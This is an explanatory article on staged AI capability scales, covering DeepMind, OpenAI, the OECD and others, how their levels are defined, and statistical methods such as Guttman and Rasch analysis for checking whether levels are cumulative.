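# Staged scales of AI capability and their use in governance

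## What a staged capability scale claims

A staged scale sorts AI systems into a small number of ordered levels, each with a number or a name and a short description. Google DeepMind has published one for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published nine, each covering one ability such as language or vision. Several AI companies have also written levels into their safety policies, which require stronger safeguards for models that reach a given level. The form comes from older scales, including technology readiness levels in aerospace, maturity levels for organisations that write software, driving automation levels, and laboratory biosafety levels.

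A level summarizes a great deal of evidence in one number. Someone who hears that a system is "at level 3" may draw three separate conclusions: that it can do everything level 2 requires, that it is more dangerous than a level 2 system, and that stricter rules should now apply to it. Evidence for one of these conclusions does little to support the others.

### Why policymakers want levels

Staged scales appeal partly because they offer a common language. People who argue over whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by the term. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Position*, the paper behind DeepMind's levels, and found that several fit at different points on a single scale. They cite driving automation as the precedent, where a standard set of levels let engineers and officials discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars in the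 same terms.

Levels also let people commit in advance. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a predefined limit on risk helps to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The same argument supports a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a company or a law requires further safeguards. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the test results, with a finished model ready for release, has a strong incentive to choose one that allows the release.

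The third use of a staged scale is to summarize test results. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* notes that test scores mean little to people outside the field, and that even researchers cannot easily tell how a score relates to performance in real situations. The OECD describes abilities in words so that policymakers need not interpret the tests themselves. But policymakers who cannot interpret the tests also cannot check the level assigned from them, and have to trust the experts who assigned it.

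Once a level enters a statute, its wording also decides whom the law covers. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal definition that drifts away from its intended goal. One of its examples is US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

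### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do, whether by benchmark, expert probing or a trial with human participants. Elicitation is the effort to get the best possible performance from a model, for instance through better instructions or extra tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its day, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves.

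The same system can reach different levels depending on how well its users prompt it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people can, but they noted that in practice it might only be "Competent", the level below, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

### Four things that people call a level

In *Levels of AGI*, level 5 means that a system outperforms every human. On the OECD's scales, it means that AI can reproduce all aspects of a human ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), it means that the user only watches. This overlap in wording causes much confusion about staged scales. It helps to distinguish four quantities: what a system can do, how much people let it do alone, how dangerous it is, and how much computing power its training took.

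An autonomy level grades how much a system may do without a person. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision that developers can make independently of the system's ability. They give the example of two AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions in some environment. One can use only a calculator but may run in the background all day without supervision. The other has many tools but may repeatedly stop to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, although it can do far less.

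Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this distinction into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. The procedure uses two five-level scales, one for capability and one for autonomy. Reviewers first grade what an agent can do, and that grade caps the autonomy they may grant it. They then consider the possible impact of its actions, who would answer for them and whether anyone could reverse them, and choose a level of autonomy with acceptable risk. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. Reversibility matters a great deal because engineers can undo a coding agent's changes to a software repository but not a command it has already sent to a chemical process. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a data engineering agent in use at the company. They graded it high on capability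 and deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy.

Danger is also distinct from capability. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit does not describe what the aircraft can do. An AI developer can likewise lower the risk from a model by adding safeguards, without changing the model's abilities. Risk also depends on what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes chances. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from DeepMind, calls these tendencies "propensities" and leaves them out of its measure of ability.

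Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. Regulators can measure compute easily and forecast it early in development, but it is a loose guide to ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and new model designs can raise capability without more compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

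### What the numbers mean

The levels of a scale are usually numbered, which makes it tempting to do arithmetic with them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types of scale by how their numbers can be used. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football players' shirts. An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. A geologist can establish that one mineral is harder than another without knowing by how much. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

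AI levels are ordinal at best, so averaging them is unsafe. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that a conclusion drawn from a sound statistic should not change under any legitimate renumbering, just as a conclusion about lengths does not change when inches are converted to centimetres. On an ordinal scale, any renumbering that preserves the order is legitimate. Suppose that system A is at levels 2, 2 and 5 on three abilities, and system B is at levels 3, 3 and 4. Their averages are 3 and about 3.3, so B leads. If the top level is labelled 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels stays the same, but A's average rises to about 4.7 and A leads, although neither system has changed. The median, or middle value, is 2 for A and 3 for B under both numberings.

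Even a median is meaningful only if level 3 on one ability is comparable to level 3 on another. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives a reason to doubt this, because its scales place abilities related to hallucination at different levels. The OECD's experts expect hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements, to be fixed at level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD concedes that it may need to harmonise these placements.

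Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply Stevens's rule. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of his typology overlook early criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. The rule is probably best read as a warning. An average of levels may do no harm in an exploratory chart, but it is hard to defend when a legal duty depends on whether the result is 2.9 or 3.1.

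Some researchers are trying to build a scale that measures how far apart AI systems are in capability. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) measures the difficulty of pattern-finding problems in bits and claims a ratio scale for the ability to solve them. Each additional bit corresponds to a doubling of the search needed to find the answer. He tested twelve language models, and their ability on this measure correlated at 0.76 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. If the claim holds, the scale would measure how far apart two models are on such problems, but not how dangerous either model is or how much it should be allowed to do alone.

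### Five claims behind a level

The publisher of a staged scale may make up to five claims for it. One is that the levels are distinct, so that the boundaries between them mark real changes. The OECD makes this claim when it describes its levels as separated by clear qualitative differences and not just gradual improvement. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, say that DeepMind's levels treat intelligence as continuous, in which case the boundaries are conventions. Zheng and colleagues admit that one boundary on their own capability ladder is blurred. Software that detects an object on the road is perceiving, but it is unclear whether estimating the object's path counts as perception or reasoning. A boundary set by convention can still be useful, as the voting age is.

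A stronger claim than that the levels have an order is that the scale is cumulative, meaning that a system at one level can do everything the lower levels require. Five pass-or-fail requirements allow 32 combinations of results, but a cumulative scale permits only six, because a system cannot pass one requirement without passing all the lower ones. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls its levels of agency cumulative, but says that a higher level "typically" includes the abilities below it. The OECD says that AI at a given level can reliably simulate all aspects of an ability "up to that level", but allows that any particular system may lack some of them. The claim is in doubt when a system is strong in some areas and weak in others that people find no harder.

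A staged scale also implies that observation can settle which level a system belongs at. This requires a placement rule, meaning a procedure for turning evidence about a system into a level, that is precise enough for two teams with the same evidence to reach the same answer. The OECD's overview requires only that a system reliably show "most aspects" of a level. On that basis, OECD experts put language models at level 3 for language in November 2024, despite the models' hallucinations and weak analytical reasoning. A rule that required every aspect would have put the same models at level 2.

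The claim that a level predicts risk needs evidence about real-world outcomes. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast. Morris and colleagues want each of their levels to come with a list of risks, but they also stress that the interface, the task and the user substantially affect harm. They say a higher level can reduce some risks, such as mistakes in carrying out a task, while introducing others, such as job losses.

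The last claim is that reaching a level is a sound trigger for action. A good trigger must predict harm and be detectable in time, and its false alarms and missed cases must be tolerable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they find current risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are less direct but currently easier to measure.

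A scale can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Models are easy to place on a scale of training compute, and the scale is cumulative because a training run that passes 10²⁶ operations has already passed 10²⁵. But the thresholds do not mark natural boundaries, and compute predicts risk poorly. Autonomy levels can be quite distinct, but an agent's developer or operator chooses its level, so the level is weak evidence of what the agent could do with fewer restrictions. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) defines five levels for aspects of how organisations use AI and states that they are analytical categories, not stages of maturity. On its scale for sustaining workforce skills, no respondent placed their organisation at level 4 or 5.

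Which of a scale's failures matter depends on how the scale is used. A regulator can use it to choose models for closer examination even if it isn't cumulative. But a regulator who waives the lower-level tests for any model that has passed a higher one is relying on the scale being cumulative, and will miss any weaknesses those tests would have found.

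## How the main scales define their levels

The best-known staged scales use different criteria to separate their levels. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI ranks a system by the percentage of skilled people it matches or outperforms. OpenAI defines its five stages by the kind of work a system can do, from holding a conversation to running an organisation. The OECD orders abilities by how hard they have been for AI. The same system can therefore be at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

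### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Performance starts at level 0, for software without AI, such as a calculator. At level 1, Emerging, a system equals or slightly outdoes an unskilled person. Level 2, Competent, requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Level 3, Expert, requires the 90th percentile, and level 4, Exceptional, the 99th. At level 5, Superhuman, a system outperforms everyone. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some later accounts still use that name.

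A system's level depends as much on who counts as a "skilled adult" as on the percentiles. From level 2 upward, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would measure English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of group matters because beating half of regular chess players is much harder than beating half of all adults, many of whom barely know the rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of frameworks for settling claims about AGI, gives the scale only partial credit on this point because the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

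The top boundary is especially hard to test. Suppose a system is exactly at the 99th percentile of skilled people, and testers compare it with 100 of them chosen at random. The chance that it beats all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so a level 4 system would often look superhuman. A larger sample makes this mistake less likely, but no sample can establish that a system outperforms every human.

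Generality has only two grades. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Combining the two grades with the performance levels gives a grid. Morris and colleagues put the Go program AlphaGo at Exceptional Narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, at Superhuman Narrow AI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging AGI, the lowest level for a general AI system. These models were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy.

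"Levels of AGI" defines a general system's level as the minimum performance it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify how many that is. In one passage, it says that a system that passes the majority of a future AGI benchmark can be assumed to have the corresponding level. In another, it predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100 percent. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 80 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under a majority rule but an Emerging AGI under a 90 percent rule. The paper also proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, so a system could lose a level without changing.

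On any single task, the levels from Competent upward are cumulative, since a system at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. The ratings of general systems are cumulative too, because an Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks and so must reach the 50th on most tasks. But it may fail at a task that a particular Competent AGI can do, because the two may reach their levels on different tasks.

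Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how a person and a system divide the work:

- At level 0, the person does everything without AI.
- At level 1, AI is a tool that automates minor parts of a task under the person's full control.
- At level 2, it is a consultant, which takes on a substantial role but only when someone calls on it.
- At level 3, it is a collaborator on an equal footing with the person.
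- At level 4, it is an "expert" that leads the work while the person gives guidance or does subtasks.
- At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

The word "expert" thus names level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy.

In "Levels of AGI", higher performance makes higher autonomy possible, but nobody has to grant it. The paper says that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Its definition of full autonomy also assumes that the system acts in line with human intentions without constant oversight and knows when to consult people, so placing a system at level 5 is partly a judgement that it deserves trust. Feng and colleagues keep that judgement out of their five autonomy levels. They describe one example agent at each level, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, tools and environment fixed.

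In a later DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning, attention and social cognition, against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many of those adults will have forgotten most of their algebra, so reaching the median on an algebra test would be easier than under the 2023 rule, which counts only people with the skill. The newer framework is more demanding about breadth, and its example profiles include a system above the human median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

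The 2026 framework still lacks many of the tests it would need. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a public competition to design evaluations for five of the abilities it covers.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale became public through press reports in July 2024. It has five stages: conversation; reasoning; agents, which take actions on a user's behalf; innovation, in which AI helps to invent things; and organisations, in which AI does the work of an organisation. Each stage is a role that AI could fill, with no figure for how well it must perform, so a poor conversationalist and an excellent one would both be at the first stage if neither could reason.

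Roles are easier to picture than percentiles and closer to the economic effects many people want to anticipate, but they are vague. Software that could run a corner shop might be useless in a national tax office, though both are organisations. The last stage also has no obvious human comparison, since no individual does the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that this stage has no counterpart on DeepMind's scale, and asked where superintelligence would fit among OpenAI's five stages.

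The stages also combine qualities that DeepMind's scale separates. Reasoning is an ability, but whether a system works as an agent depends partly on the tools and permissions its operator gives it. An operator could let a chatbot that reasons badly send messages from an email account. That chatbot would have the role of the third stage without the ability of the second, so the order of the stages is open to dispute.

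OpenAI's charter separately defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues matched that definition to their level 4, Exceptional AGI. They also objected that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, which legal or ethical concerns may prevent even when a system could do the work. The organisation stage is ambiguous in the same way. AI might reach it by being able to do an organisation's work, or only once it actually does that work in some organisation.

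### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales, as a beta version on 3 June 2025 and invited criticism. Six scales cover thinking and communication: language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, metacognition (together with critical thinking), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects), and robotic intelligence (acting independently in natural surroundings). The work took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

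Each scale runs from problems that AI has solved, such as the retrieval behind Google Search, to full human equivalence at level 5. On the manipulation scale, for example, the surroundings become more cluttered and the objects harder to handle with each level. At level 1, a robot moves cereal boxes between locations it has been taught in advance. At level 2, it picks up toy blocks scattered on a table and puts them in a container. Setting a table for a meal is a level 3 task, and unloading a dishwasher is level 4. At level 5, a robot can help a person get dressed, which requires it to handle soft materials carefully around a moving body.

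Other scales use quite different steps. The first three levels of the OECD's creativity scale require output to be valuable, then also novel, then also surprising. The problem-solving scale depends largely on how much of the problem someone has already set out. A level 1 system receives the problem in precise technical terms, a level 3 system can work from a description in everyday language, and a level 4 system has to notice the problem in a complex social situation. The metacognition scale grades tasks only by how much they require monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking. One level 1 example is a robot that must work out whether it can cook vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and how long that will take. Finding a vaguely named file and emailing it to someone is a level 5 example, although the robot's task may be harder overall.

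The meaning of "human equivalence" varies across the OECD's scales. Level 5 for creativity means matching world-class creators, while the general population is at level 4. Level 5 for vision means seeing as well as people do, and for manipulation it means matching a skilled person. The OECD acknowledges that its scales switch between average and expert human performance and plans to clarify the baselines. For now, a system at level 5 for vision and level 4 for creativity might match ordinary people at both.

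Most of the scales also combine several dimensions in each level. The language scale has six: command of meaning, modality (such as speech or text), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A system can be strong on one and weak on another, and the level does not show which. The OECD put both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

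The OECD says that it ordered the levels by difficulty for AI, which differs from the order in which children acquire abilities, although the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform calls the scales "developmental" and links them to human developmental psychology. For example, children can help to tidy a kitchen years before they learn to keep accounts. The knowledge scale places financial accounting at level 1, because computers have long been good at storing and retrieving structured records, and household tasks at level 4, because they require learning in changing surroundings.

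The OECD relies on this order of difficulty to claim that a rating covers everything "up to that level". The claim does not follow for a single system, because one program might do a hard task while another does the easier ones, and there might be no program that does both. The OECD allows for this by saying that its scales describe the general state of the art, and that abilities which work in narrow applications may be hard to integrate into one general system. The claim is therefore best read as describing what AI systems can do collectively. A hospital that wants to buy one of those systems learns little from the rating about that product's weaknesses.

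The OECD presents its indicators as a more practical way to define AGI. It objects that DeepMind's superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform 100 percent of humans, is abstract and hard to measure. The objection is reasonable, although the OECD also describes that level as covering all tasks, whereas DeepMind requires only most. The OECD suggests treating level 5 on every one of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of those scales grade robots, so a system without a body could be an AGI by DeepMind's definition, which excludes physical tasks, but not by the OECD's.

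### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades of generality

DeepMind's grid classifies both a program that plays only Go and a fully self-driving car as narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this binary treatment of generality. They argue that it comes in degrees, and that a reasonable forecast of an agent's impact requires knowing how general the agent is.

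The generality scale has five grades above a null grade, G.0. A G.1 agent masters one task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones. A G.2 agent handles a family of related tasks, such as board games. A G.3 agent works across domains that draw on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. A G.4 agent covers most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 agent can do every human cognitive task in every domain. The scale places AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3.

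The objection applies more to DeepMind's grid than to its definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks and treat the share of tasks required as an open research question, but their grid divides that range at only one point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it at several, which is useful because an agent that can handle only driving may need rules specific to transport, while a general-purpose agent can spread risks across many sectors. DeepMind's AGI, which needs to do most cognitive tasks but not all of them, would sit at about G.4 by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions.

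But their grades barely measure how well an agent performs. G.2 requires "mastery" and G.3 requires an agent to operate "successfully", but they set no human percentile or pass mark for either term. Two agents that cover the same domains can receive the same grade even if one makes far more mistakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade agents on autonomy (adapted from the driving automation levels), goal complexity, and efficacy, which is the agent's power to affect its surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one grade above ChatGPT-3.5 on all three.

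Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy by, in effect, adding two ordinal ranks. They rank the agent's impact within its environment as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the environment as simulated, mediated by people, or physical, then read the grade from a grid. If impact is numbered from 1 to 3 and environment from 0 to 2, every grade in the grid equals the sum of the two ranks, except the zeros for agents that only observe. The grid therefore treats one step in impact as equal to one step in environment. A constrained agent in the physical world receives E.3, as does an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation, even though a robot with only a few possible actions can injure someone and a program confined to a simulation cannot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as a heuristic whose weights may need to change for particular uses.

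### Tests, judges and purposes

Some scales set numerical thresholds for every level. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has five levels, AAI-0 to AAI-4. At AAI-1, for example, a system must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60 percent of the time when conditions change mildly. At AAI-2, it must keep improving relative to the resources it uses, for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Two teams with the same data would disagree less about a system's level under these rules than under a criterion such as "most tasks". But precise numbers do not make the levels meaningful without an explanation of why seven days of improvement, rather than six, marks a new kind of system.

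The gates are not cumulative either. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows and allows at most one tool. AAI-1 requires a score of only 0.5, on bounded tasks, and at least three tools. A system that passes the AAI-1 gate therefore fails the AAI-0 gate, so the two levels describe different kinds of system.

Who assigns the level matters most when the tests are vague. Morris and colleagues placed the example systems on their scale themselves and called the placements approximate. They proposed no benchmark, partly because they thought many organisations and disciplines should help design one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that choosing benchmarks, certifying results and revising the scale all remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems the scale would rate. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest when it applies its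 own stages. The OECD does not sell AI models, but it relies on expert judgement where tests are missing. Its manipulation scale, for instance, has no comprehensive benchmark for level 4 or 5.

None of the main scales automatically attaches a legal duty or required safeguard to a level. OpenAI's stages describe progress, and its safeguards depend on separate High and Critical levels in its safety policy. Morris and colleagues want their levels to inform risk assessment and give regulators clear criteria, but they leave a full analysis of each level's risks to later work. The OECD intends its indicators to inform policy on work and education without prescribing decisions. In a later paper mapping the indicators to occupations, the OECD (2026) cautions that actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*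 reports that office and administrative support jobs came closest to current AI capabilities in that analysis.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the most guidance for decisions. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Their grades could help a regulator choose a form of oversight, but without a test for each grade, a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about which form applies.

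| Scale | What it grades | Unit of comparison | Is the order cumulative? | Is a test specified? | Who decides the level? | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Human percentile on most tasks | Yes, by the definition of the thresholds | No | No body named; the authors placed examples | Describe progress and inform risk assessment |
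| Morris and colleagues: autonomy levels | Division of work between person and AI | Role of the AI | No; lower levels remain available as choices | No | Designers and users | Guide the design of human-AI interaction |
| OpenAI's five stages | Kind of work AI can do | Role of the AI | Suggested by the sequence | No | OpenAI | Describe progress |
| OECD: nine indicators | Nine human abilities | Difficulty for AI, up to human equivalence | Yes for AI as a whole, not for each system | For some levels | Expert groups | Inform policy without prescribing it |
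| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: generality | Breadth of an agent's abilities | Range of task domains | Not explicitly | No | The authors placed examples | Guide the choice of oversight |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Autonomy and related abilities | Numerical scores | No; some gates exclude higher-level systems | Numerical gates | Auditors using published thresholds | Give labels such as AGI a fixed meaning |

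## Whether the levels come in a fixed order

If a scale is cumulative, no system should pass a higher level and fail a lower one. Psychologists have tested predictions of this kind since the 1940s, and their methods also work for AI systems. Whether the levels come in a fixed order depends on the systems being compared and on whether people or AI models set the order of difficulty.

### Testing for a cumulative order

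On a Guttman scale, the strictest kind of cumulative scale, everyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. To measure how closely real results fit this pattern, a tester ranks the items by how many test-takers pass them, then counts the responses that break the pattern as errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of responses that are errors. The customary minimum is 0.90, which *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) traces to Louis Guttman's 1950 work.

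The results below, for six systems and five stages, are invented:

| System | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| E | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| F | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

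System D passes three stages, so on a cumulative scale they should be stages 1, 2 and 3. It fails stage 3 and passes stage 4 instead, which makes two errors. System F passes four stages but fails stage 2 and passes stage 5, which adds two more errors. With four errors in 30 responses, the coefficient is about 0.87, just below the threshold.

A more lenient rule counts only the results that would have to change for each row to become cumulative. D would fit if it had failed stage 4, and F would fit if it had passed stage 2, so each has one error. The coefficient rises to 0.93 and the scale passes. According to Linacre, Guttman arranged his tables to minimise errors, as this rule does, whereas some statistical packages use total scores.

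A more serious flaw is that the coefficient is high whenever nearly everyone passes some items and nearly everyone fails the rest. Suppose that 98 percent of systems pass each of the first four stages, 2 percent pass the fifth, and success at each stage is independent of success at the others. The coefficient would still be at least 0.96 under either rule. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny, 1977) therefore proposed ways to estimate how much reproducibility chance alone would produce.

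Loevinger's H corrects for chance. For each pair of stages, a tester counts the systems that fail the easier stage and pass the harder one. H is 1 minus the ratio of these reversals to the number expected if the stages were unrelated. The six invented systems produce four reversals, and chance would produce about 3.2, so H is about −0.26. *Guttman error graphs* (Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos, 2026) sets out the usual reading, in which values below 0.3 are poor and values above 0.5 are strong. The invented scale can clear the 0.90 threshold even though its results are less orderly than chance. Six systems are too few for a real test, but a test confined to the leading models of one year would not have many more.

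A scale can also have a good overall H but a bad boundary between two levels. Reichenheim and colleagues present a simulated scale that is strong overall, yet the reversals for individual pairs of items range from none to 67 percent of the number expected by chance. If a rule depends on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, the test should cover that boundary separately.

Average pass rates cannot show whether the levels come in a fixed order either. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* reports that fewer infants passed the later tasks, but notes that this did not establish that each infant passed the tasks in that order. The researchers also merged tasks of similar difficulty and counted an infant who passed either task as passing the merged stage. Merging hides any reversals between the two tasks, so a scale with a few broad levels will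 tend to look more orderly than one with many narrow levels.

### Allowing for chance

On a strict Guttman scale, one careless mistake counts as a violation. The Rasch model is more forgiving because it treats each result as a matter of probability. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every item a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, writes the chance of a pass as:

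exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher passes it 73 percent of the time. If an easy item and a hard item are two units apart, a system midway between them passes the easy one 73 percent of the time and the hard one 27 percent of the time. If the two results are independent, it fails the easy item and passes the hard one about 7 percent of the time. A few such reversals are therefore compatible with a single order, but a system that reliably passes hard items and fails easy ones is not.

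Researchers can apply both tests to the same scale. *Assessing early childhood developmental functioning in the parental screening tool* checked a child-development questionnaire for strict Guttman order and then for fit to the Rasch model.

The testing procedure can also create an order that does not exist in the abilities themselves. Tutz describes sequential models, in which a test-taker attempts each step only after completing the one before. In the problem √(9.0/0.3 − 5), a test-taker must do the division and the subtraction before taking the square root, but the square root may be the easiest step. Similarly, if an AI company runs its level 4 tests only on models that have passed level 3, its records will never contain a model that passed level 4 and failed level 3. To find out whether the order holds, the company would have to give every model the tests for every level.

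### A single dimension in benchmark scores

The best evidence for a common order comes from benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that are good at mathematics therefore tend to be good at coding and reasoning too. But if scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks will rank about one pair of models in four in opposite orders.

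The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses this shared ranking into one number per model. To develop the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0.

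This method can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues chose a single number mainly for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully describe a model's capabilities.

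Even a perfect fit would not make the benchmarks cumulative. A staged scale needs a stable order of tests as well as of models, and the formula fixes only the order of models. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, and another has difficulty 2.2 and slope 1. GPT-4 would score 17 percent on the first and 35 percent on the second, while GPT-5 would score 93 percent on the first and 61 percent on the second. GPT-5 would score higher on both, but the second benchmark would be easier for GPT-4, despite its higher difficulty value, and the first would be easier for GPT-5.

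### Models from different years

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will rank them the same way. Epoch AI gives the example of time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The available results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

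Correlations across models from different years can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Three models from 2023 score 10, 20 and 30 on mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on computer use. Three models from 2026 score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 90, 80 and 70 on computer use. Within each year, the best model at mathematics is the worst at computer use, and the correlation between the two skills is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.86. Someone who saw only the correlation across all six might conclude that a 2026 model with excellent mathematics must also be excellent at computer use.

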